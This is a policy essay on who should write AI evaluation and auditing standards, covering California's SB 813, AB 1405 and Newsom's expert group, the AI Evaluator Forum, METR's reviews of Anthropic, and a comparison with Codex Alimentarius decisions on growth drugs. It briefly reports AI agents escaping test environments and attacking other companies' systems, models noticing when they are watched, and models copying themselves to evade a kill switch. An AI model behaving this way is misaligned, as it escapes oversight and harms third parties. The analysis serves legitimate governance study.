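The design Omidyar Network describes comes close to separating policy from science, and would have been a good one. The bill separated the two less clearly, because the commission would have chosen the outcomes and also written the standards for assessing a system.

Part of the industry's case against auditing was circular, and a legislator who accepted it could start with neither audit requirements nor rules for auditors. California legislators had put audit requirements into several earlier AI bills, and none had become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced this to a letter about an earlier version of AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors. In the letter, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards. The committee concluded that the state first needed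 rules on who may audit. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, then argued in August that designating auditors was premature until legislators decided which uses of AI need an audit.

### What the Legislature passed

McNerney removed the commission from the bill on 24 August, along with the instructions to develop minimum and advanced standards. The amendments also made explicit that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the changes the next day but still opposed the bill. The cuts look like a concession to industry, though the cost of a new state body may have mattered too. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

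The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and develop procedures for suspending one. It must also convene working groups to advise on these criteria and on "the identification of standards".

The working groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Others may join but have no guaranteed place. The agency has to consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, AI auditors and universities only "as appropriate". Workers therefore lost their guaranteed vote on the standards and are now among the groups the agency might consult. Evaluators never had a guaranteed seat, but some could now take part as AI safety experts.

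Legislators presumably specified competitors because a rival's engineer will notice wording that suits only one company. But rivals all gain from requirements that are cheap to meet, and the safety experts would be the main check on those. The law doesn't fix the proportions, so a group of twelve engineers and two safety experts would satisfy it. A balance rule like those American standards bodies use would not allow such a group.

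The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, but the law sets no date for doing so. It also does not require the agency or legislators to adopt the findings or explain why they rejected them. Participants have less formal power and less responsibility than they would have had under the June bill. For example, an engineer who argues for a weak test in a working group does not have to vote for it in public.

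"Identifying" a standard could still matter in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill doesn't establish who identifies a standard, by what criteria or through what procedure. This is a good objection whichever side one is on. A working group might name an undemanding standard in its findings. If that is enough to identify it, engineers from AI companies will have helped choose the evidence their employers can use against injured people. If officials must formally adopt the standard first, they can refuse. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is right, unless the agency settles the matter by publishing a list of identified standards.

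The law's rules on independence are more specific. According to the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. In choosing IVOs, the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The law doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer, so the agency would have to address that in its own criteria.

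AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, adds rules for all AI auditors, including those that never become IVOs. Mondaq summarises the rules. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of a company's AI controls under California law must first join a state register. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, accept work where an outside interest would be likely to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the requirements, which gives accounting firms an advantage over specialist testers.

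Illinois legislators took nearly the opposite approach. In May 2026 they passed a bill that would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The profession has not yet agreed on how to do these audits, so the first auditors would have a great deal of freedom to decide what a proper audit is. But the bill would create immediate demand for audits, whereas California is choosing auditors whom no developer has to hire.

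### The governor's expert group

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 nine days after signing SB 813. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The order brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

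Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November on stronger laws. He asked whether auditors should work inside AI laboratories, whether someone outside the company should verify its safety plans, and which incidents developers should have to report. He also asked whether the state could require a "kill switch" for advanced models, an idea in a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

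The group has reported. The Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the four:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House Chief Digital Officer
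- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on new kinds of legal and regulatory systems for AI
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who once led the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies how to govern new technology and has advised the US AI Safety Institute

The four are mostly generalists with unusually relevant experience. Hadfield's and Reich's work brings them close to the people who test models, but none of the four is there as a working evaluator or as a representative of a developer, trade union or consumer group. This was a reasonable choice for the questions Newsom asked, because whether a state should license auditors or have the power to shut down a model is mainly a matter of law and institutional design. An evaluator could contribute more on whether a kill switch would work against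 a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

The absence of people who speak for workers or consumers may have mattered more. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true of the licensing and access rules, but it is less clear for the tests, because an auditor who can judge whether a model helps to make a weapon has no particular skill in judging whether it treats job applicants fairly. Newsom's questions had also directed the group towards catastrophes, so its membership doesn't fully explain the report's narrow focus.

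The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set mandatory baseline requirements for safety, security and transparency. That would restore and strengthen a power that legislators had removed from SB 813 twelve weeks earlier. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the requirements into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings.

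This arrangement follows the division between policy and science more closely than the seven-member commission did. Officials would choose what a developer must achieve, and evaluators would choose how to check it. But designing a test involves many small decisions about how much evidence is enough. One IVO might turn "the model must not help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack" into 20 easy tasks and another into 200 hard ones. If developers could pick their IVO, the one with the easy tasks would get more business. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would remove that advantage. Regulators would still need some evaluators of their own to recognize from the unredacted findings that the 20 tasks were too easy.

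None of these recommendations is binding. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In the statement that CalMatters quotes, Becerra did not mention state standards. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress is considering similar questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. All three give the main decisions to officials instead of a mixed board like the one in SB 813, and leave stronger state laws in place.

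The proposals differ in what the regulator would do with the evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have an under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers' practices. An earlier draft, from June, would have had a federal centre write voluntary standards and set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. That draft resembled California's plan, except that it would have required large developers to hire an IVO.

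Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the regulator would have to decide each time how much risk is acceptable, whatever the evaluators reported. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would not depend on a developer's fees, but the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Economists, security specialists and the public have as much to offer on that decision as people who test models.

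Outsiders' influence on any such regulator would depend on how it takes advice. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider public comments, but they can issue voluntary guidance without doing so. Because FRONTIER relies less on binding standards, it could give advocacy groups, which might prefer binding rules anyway, fewer rights to comment.

Some developers will need auditors before any of these proposals can pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. California's criteria for who is qualified to do such audits are due four months later.

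## Evaluators writing rules for their own profession

Until California publishes its criteria, a developer that needs an outside auditor has few rules to go by. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, wrote some of the most specific ones. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. In September 2026 it published an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff.

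### Who belongs to the Forum

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum has twelve member organisations. One is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Another is CDT, the digital rights group that objected to the EU code's treatment of discrimination. CDT's membership gives at least one advocacy group a voice, but most other members are evaluators or work closely with them.

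Transluce describes the members as "collaborating to set standards". Neither that description nor the letter mentions a vote, a public comment period or a route for appeals, all of which ANSI requires for an American national standard. Anyone outside the Forum who thought AEF-1 too weak could criticise it in public, but had no obvious right to an answer.

People who are not evaluators also signed the letter, which had more than 100 signatories at its release and later more than 200. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; a psychologist who studies technology and the developing brain; and Rob Reich, one of the four experts who advised California. Their support shows that the proposals appeal to people who would not be hired to do the evaluations, though signing gave them little say over the wording.

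### The letter's five conditions

The left column summarises the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The right column shows the terms on which six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October. The terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

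| What the letter calls for | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership or control by an AI company, no other significant business with it, and no pay that depends on the findings | METR takes no payment from AI companies, apart from some free computing |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | METR is the only evaluator with this level of access |
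| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with redactions only for reasons such as privacy and security | METR can publish without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings |
| The same access as the company's own senior risk assessors | Laptops, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |

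Anthropic's terms come fairly close to what the letter asks for, but a company that can't veto a report can still decline to invite its writers back. The letter also protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, and an evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if the staff are afraid to answer. In October OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

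The conditions don't cover how much risk is acceptable or what a company must do when an evaluator finds a danger. The Forum sought authority over the science and left the policy response to others.

The letter's first condition, however, would also benefit the Forum's members commercially. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The two companies also have a joint business group, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. The condition would rule Accenture out as an evaluator, and rightly, because Accenture would lose sales by reporting that the tools were dangerous. But it would also remove a large competitor of the Forum's members. When a rule benefits the people who wrote it, somebody who doesn't benefit should check it, even if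 the rule is right.

### Why evaluators should lead on methods

Evaluators know how long a test takes. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five for the Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. A legislator or columnist would struggle to judge whether four days was enough without asking an evaluator.

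Evaluators also know how tests fail. A benchmark may be too easy to tell the best models apart, or a model may have seen the questions during training. A prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. Anthropic has warned that scores can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). If a standard ignored these problems, a developer's model could pass the test without being any safer.

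Direct access gives evaluators a third advantage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. People without that access must rely on what the companies choose to publish.

But testing skill is not enough to decide what a good answer looks like. Anthropic gives the example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refuses every time gets a perfect score but fails people who need help. A statistician can work out how many conversations to sample, but a clinician or crisis line volunteer can better judge which replies are harmful. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design tests together. Evaluators should therefore lead on sampling, scoring and error rates, and other people should help define what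 the tests are meant to measure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report claiming that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". This was before METR's employees moved in, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that the company's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter the conclusions.

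The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

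This added the news about monitoring and the reason for the low risk, neither of which an ordinary reader could have supplied. The reason affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, the next model needs a fresh assessment, whereas good monitoring might also work on the next model.

The word "low" is partly a judgement, because no test gives the probability of a catastrophe. The reviewers had to combine the evidence with their own view of what a model would need to do to cause one. Readers can't tell whether "low" means 4% or one in 10,000, and those could fall on opposite sides of a regulator's limit. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight as expert opinion, but a regulator would need it as a number or a range.

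In November, METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Whether they had depends partly on test results, on which evaluators are experts, and partly on the meaning of Anthropic's wording, which a lawyer may interpret just as well.

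Both reviews are evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. When a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows, and outsiders can't tell how many it blocked.

### Dependence and immature science

METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, recalls evaluators telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

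Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". They choose their reviewers, and only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist. The Forum's letter proposes that every leading developer be required to embed several of these organisations, which would gain a great deal from such a rule.

The quality of the science is another reason for caution, as evaluators themselves often admit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to make sure that results apply much beyond the setting tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results get less accurate as the subject grows from a single model to a whole system or several interacting agents: "It's a mess." Dan Selsam of OpenAI warned that models increasingly notice when they are being watched,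 so evaluators are losing the ability to see how models behave when unwatched.

Mallen did not conclude that testing is useless. He thought there was strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Weak methods are a good reason to revise standards often and to stop developers from presenting a pass as proof of safety, but not to let people who know even less about the methods choose them.

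Evaluators' rules about their own independence deserve less deference than their rules about testing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages but seems to ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields like medicine. About a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. He identified several gaps:

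- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time. It does not ask about a job they left last month or one they hope to get. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.
- The standard bars control by the developer under evaluation, but not control by its rival. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not the vote.
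- A donor to an evaluator can hold an undisclosed stake in an AI company.

The first gap has already mattered. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. He shows that many evaluators have ties to AI companies, but does not show that any of these ties changed a finding. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, points out that people with the right expertise will usually have had contact with the industry. Excluding them all would leave hardly anyone to do the tests.

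METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a test that is better than a fixed list. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. The weakness is that METR's staff answer on the outsider's behalf. A panel of outsiders could answer instead, and its members would not need to know how to test a model.

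### How far the remedies go

Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on what it finds about any one developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Today, an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer could lose that 40% by publishing a harsh report. Under a pooled scheme, its income would depend on whoever distributes the money. The industry body should not have that role, because the developers would then collectively regain the influence each had given up.

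Pooling would do little for METR, which already refuses developers' money and depends on them mainly for access. A law could secure that access by giving qualified evaluators a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw after a bad report. The Tech Policy Press proposal calls charitable money unpredictable and insufficient, and Bak-Coleman traces some of it to billionaires who also invest in AI companies.

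Disclosure takes fewer resources and has already produced useful information. Without SecureBio's checklist, the public would probably not know that the group had four days to test Astra. But publishing the figure did not give SecureBio more time. Disclosure works best when somebody can act on it, such as a regulator who can refuse to count a rushed test.

How much several evaluators help depends on how different they are. If each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%. If they all use the same benchmark, it could be close to 30%. They also need to publish separately, because a developer that can choose which report to release will choose the most favorable one. OpenAI's November announcement of embedded assessors named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor,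 invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require an evaluator to disclose that sort of tie but would not forbid it.

Publishing methods lets other evaluators find mistakes, but publishing the questions can ruin a test because developers may train later models on them. Evaluators can get most of the benefit by publishing the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the way they prompted the model, and letting a second evaluator see the questions in private. Redactions are harder to work around. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can judge METR's reasoning only from the evidence that remains.

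### The comparison with bond ratings

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who favours pooled funding, compares AI auditing with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so they could shop around for the rating they wanted. Accenture's position at Anthropic is similar, since Anthropic chose its examiner and pays it.

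METR's position differs from that of a credit rating agency. Bond sellers needed good ratings to attract buyers, so agencies competed to provide them. AI developers have mostly been able to release models without outside approval, and evaluators compete for access. The greater danger at present is that evaluators will leave out unfavorable findings, rather than sell favorable ones. The comparison with bond ratings will fit better as audits become more valuable to developers. In California, for example, an audit can now help a developer in court.

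Bad evaluations could be harder to detect in AI than in credit rating. Thousands of bonds mature or default, so investors can eventually compare their ratings with what happened. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so an evaluator who always says the risk is low could keep a good reputation for years.

CDT, writing from inside the Forum, also warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. CDT's Matt O'Shaughnessy adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent testing for show. They could both be right if the law sets a demanding minimum and evaluators remain free to look for problems beyond it.

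### The governments' guide to testing

Government institutes have also written guidance for evaluators. Their network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

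In February 2026 the network listed unsettled questions, including what evaluators with little money should test first and how much they should publish. It completed its first best-practice document in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that industry leaders and civil society organisations attended. The best-practice document credits the network's members and builds on guidance from NIST. Companies and campaigners were therefore at the meeting where the institutes presented the document, but there is no sign that they helped to write it.

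That was reasonable for such a narrow text. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing tests that software can grade. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, and record every change to a prompt. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover agents escaping from test environments, which alarmed California's governor, although the network plans to give agents particular attention next.

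Even this text contains a choice about whose interests count. It advises evaluators to consider the business's aims and gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer may want a tool that rarely misses a strong candidate, while another may want one that filters out more weak ones. The second tool will probably reject more people who could have done the job. An evaluator can measure how many, but the example treats the choice between the tools as the employer's decision and doesn't mention what the applicants might want.

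## Food safety and the UN's AI panel: one body assesses, another decides

In international food safety, scientists estimate the harm and governments choose how much of it to accept, so the company selling the product does neither. This system is called Codex Alimentarius, Latin for "food code". Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created its governing body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in 1963.

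Codex standards are voluntary, but they have carried legal weight since the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995. The Council of the EU's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft statement by European governments, explains that national food rules based on a Codex standard are presumed to comply with WTO agreements. European companies get much the same benefit from following a harmonised standard.

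Under the risk analysis rules of Codex Alimentarius, expert bodies convened by FAO and WHO are mainly responsible for assessing risks. The Commission and its committees, where governments sit, manage the risks. For drugs given to farm animals, the expert body is the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). It works out how much of a drug a person can safely eat every day for life, and recommends a limit on the residue in each kind of meat. A committee of governments discusses the recommendation, and the Commission then decides whether to adopt it.

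Industry and consumer groups attend as observers, who may speak but not vote. Some outsiders join national delegations, which can vote. In 2012 the American delegation included eight non-governmental advisers, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

### How JECFA reached its number

The longest fight over this arrangement concerned ractopamine, a drug that farmers add to feed to make pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. It can also affect the heart. JECFA started from a small study of human volunteers, in which a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. It divided this dose by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by another 5 because the study was so small (JECFA 2010). The result was 1.34, which it rounded down to 1, so someone who weighs 60 kg could safely eat 60 micrograms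 a day.

JECFA recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. A person who ate standard portions with residues at those limits would take in about 50 micrograms a day, a little under the safe amount. A later estimate, using typical residues instead of the maximum, was 9 micrograms.

JECFA chose the 10 and the 5 by judgment, not measurement. If it had divided by 10 twice, the safe amount for the same person would have been about 40 micrograms. The first estimate of intake would have exceeded that amount, and the second would still have been well below it. Whether the limits look safe depends partly on how much one distrusts a small study and on whether one plans for the worst case or the typical one. The National Research Council called such choices "risk assessment policy". JECFA at least showed its arithmetic, so anyone could see where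 it had added caution.

### Two objections about the science

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks for the EU, reviewed this work in 2009 and concluded that the study of volunteers it started from could not support any safe daily amount. With so many uncertainties, EFSA wrote, "more or less arbitrary estimations prevail", so it proposed no limits.

JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation, not the raw data, and that studies in monkeys supported the safe amount. Both groups of scientists had looked at much the same weakness. JECFA dealt with it by dividing by five, while EFSA declined to give a number. They disagreed about how much evidence is enough, so neither was obviously wrong. A vote among governments could not show which was right, but Codex had given the job to JECFA, so JECFA's answer stood.

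China's objection was about ractopamine residues in pig lungs. Its scientists fed the drug to pigs of different breeds in three studies. In one of them, the lungs contained more of the drug than the liver or kidneys did, and still had detectable amounts nine days after the pigs stopped eating it. JECFA had not recommended a limit for lungs, and the studies it originally relied on had not measured residues there. But China told Codex that such organs are an important part of the diet for most consumers in Asian countries.

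Five experts, all based in Europe or the United States, reviewed the Chinese data in 2010 and confirmed the limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat. According to a summary on Schweitzer Online, a bookseller's site, they found that intake would stay within the safe amount except in the case of lung, and they lacked data on how much lung people eat. The JECFA secretary was more reassuring in 2011, according to the official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), and told the Commission that people generally eat lung in place of other meat and that the residues did not indicate a health concern.

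China had found a real gap because it knew what its people eat, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew about hill sheep. A committee that consults people with this kind of knowledge before the assessment starts could save several years. The episode also offers some evidence that the experts were independent, since four of the five were based in EU countries and they upheld limits that the EU opposed.

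### Farming, trade and trust

The EU first objected in 2007, when its delegation told the committee on veterinary drugs that it could not support the limits because EU law did not allow drugs of this type for promoting growth. The committee noted that this was not a scientific reason and sent the limits on to the Commission. The EU later told the Commission that it opposed drugs whose only purpose is to promote growth and that there were "unanswered safety questions".

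The American Institute in Taiwan's *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), which sets out the US government's view, treats the EU's request for an EFSA review of the drug as a search for a scientific excuse. The US was a party to the dispute and had a commercial interest in selling meat, but the sequence of events fits its account. However, the EU's motive for requesting the review is weak evidence about whether EFSA's answer was correct.

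The 1996 EU law was also meant to protect health. Farmers were using drugs of this type illegally, and legislators thought misuse could seriously harm people who ate the meat. JECFA could not consider this, because its job is to assess residues when farmers use a drug as recommended. Governments are responsible for enforcement. So if a government didn't trust farmers to follow the label, the scientific assessment didn't address its health concern. An AI standard would leave a similar gap if it tested models only with their safeguards on and assumed that nobody would remove them.

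Other objections were plainly about policy. Opposing delegations mentioned consumers' concerns, and European governments also cared about animal welfare. China argued that a standard would lack credibility without the support of China and the EU, which together produced 70% of the world's pork.

The supporters had interests too. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* describes the result as a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade. The US told the Commission, correctly, that no government would have to permit the drug, but a Codex limit makes it easier for exporters to challenge a country that bans their meat. The argument that Codex should follow the science also supported a rule that helped these exporters sell more.

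### The vote in 2012

Codex tried hard to avoid a vote. After a deadlock in 2010, its chair gathered an informal group of 11 members, including the EU, China and the US, with an industry federation and Consumers International as observers. The group met several times but failed to agree. In 2011 the Commission decided by 68 to 59 not to vote on the limits at that session (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

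In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA records the results:

- 92 to 41 for voting in secret
- 68 to 64 for going ahead with a vote on the limits
- 69 to 67 for adopting them

WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed.

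A secret ballot protects a small country from pressure by its trading partners, but it also means nobody can find out how many of the 67 doubted the science and how many disliked the drug for other reasons. Afterwards, each side described the dispute in the way that suited it. USDA attributed the opposition mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns", while the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) began with "outstanding safety concerns".

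The division of labour did protect JECFA's findings. After eight years of argument among governments, the limits were still the ones JECFA had recommended in 2004. Delegates could reject a limit, but they did not lower it, say from 10 to 7, to win more votes.

It did not settle whether farmers should use the drug. That October the Council of the EU (2012) kept the ban on both the drug and imports of meat from treated animals. It said the policy was based on scientific uncertainty and also took account of concerns about animal health and welfare. In the earlier draft, these were "ethical concerns", but the announced version left out "ethical".

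### Which reasons count at Codex

Dropping that word made sense under the Codex rules. Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* requires standards to rest on "sound scientific analysis and evidence". The Commission may also consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health or fair trade. But these factors must not affect the scientific basis of the assessment, and they count only if countries can accept them worldwide, or across the region for a regional standard. Anyone who raises a concern about economic interests should support it with figures.

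The worldwide test is useful because, without it, a country could invent a moral objection to foreign pork to protect its own pig farmers. But the test is nearly circular, because governments argue about a factor only when they don't all accept it. If the EU objects to a growth drug because it thinks the drug is bad for pigs, that reason fails the test if the US disagrees.

Countries that agree on how much health protection people need but differ on something else may also abstain from accepting the standard, without necessarily stopping others from adopting it. This seems a sensible way to handle a disagreement about farming. It is less attractive to a country that expects a trade dispute, since WTO rules generally require a scientific justification for food safety measures stricter than the Codex standard.

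The rules therefore let governments state policy objections openly but give them a strong reason to add a scientific one. The EU did both. It was always open about its opposition to growth drugs, but it emphasized safety more after the committee set aside the EU's first reason.

Even without such incentives, the two kinds of reason would be hard to separate. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and “Other Factors” in Codex Decisions* (1998) argued that risk assessments themselves contain value judgements, two years before Heather Douglas's article on the subject. As an observer, the group could put this argument to Codex but could not vote on the principles.

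Codex Alimentarius tried a more orderly approach with zilpaterol, another growth drug for cattle. In 2022 its chair and vice-chairs wrote that the disagreement was about policy goals, not the risk assessment. They added that these goals did not count as "other legitimate factors", because countries had not agreed on them globally.

At the 2023 session the chair, Steve Wearne, dealt with the science first. Consultations with about 90 members had found no new scientific concerns, and the Commission reconfirmed that JECFA's work was a sound basis for the limits. Thailand accepted the assessment but worried about people who eat other kinds of offal, and Wearne replied that members could propose limits for those foods too. The Commission then turned to policy. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) describes a British proposal for a footnote that might let countries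 formally decline to accept the standard. China and Thailand were interested, but the proposal failed after the US and others argued that it would devalue the standard.

The Commission adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. The EU and China still opposed them. The limits received 64% of the votes cast, compared with 51% for ractopamine. Wearne's method may not explain the increase, because the drugs were different and the later vote followed another decade of debate. A two-thirds rule like ISO's would have blocked the limits for both drugs.

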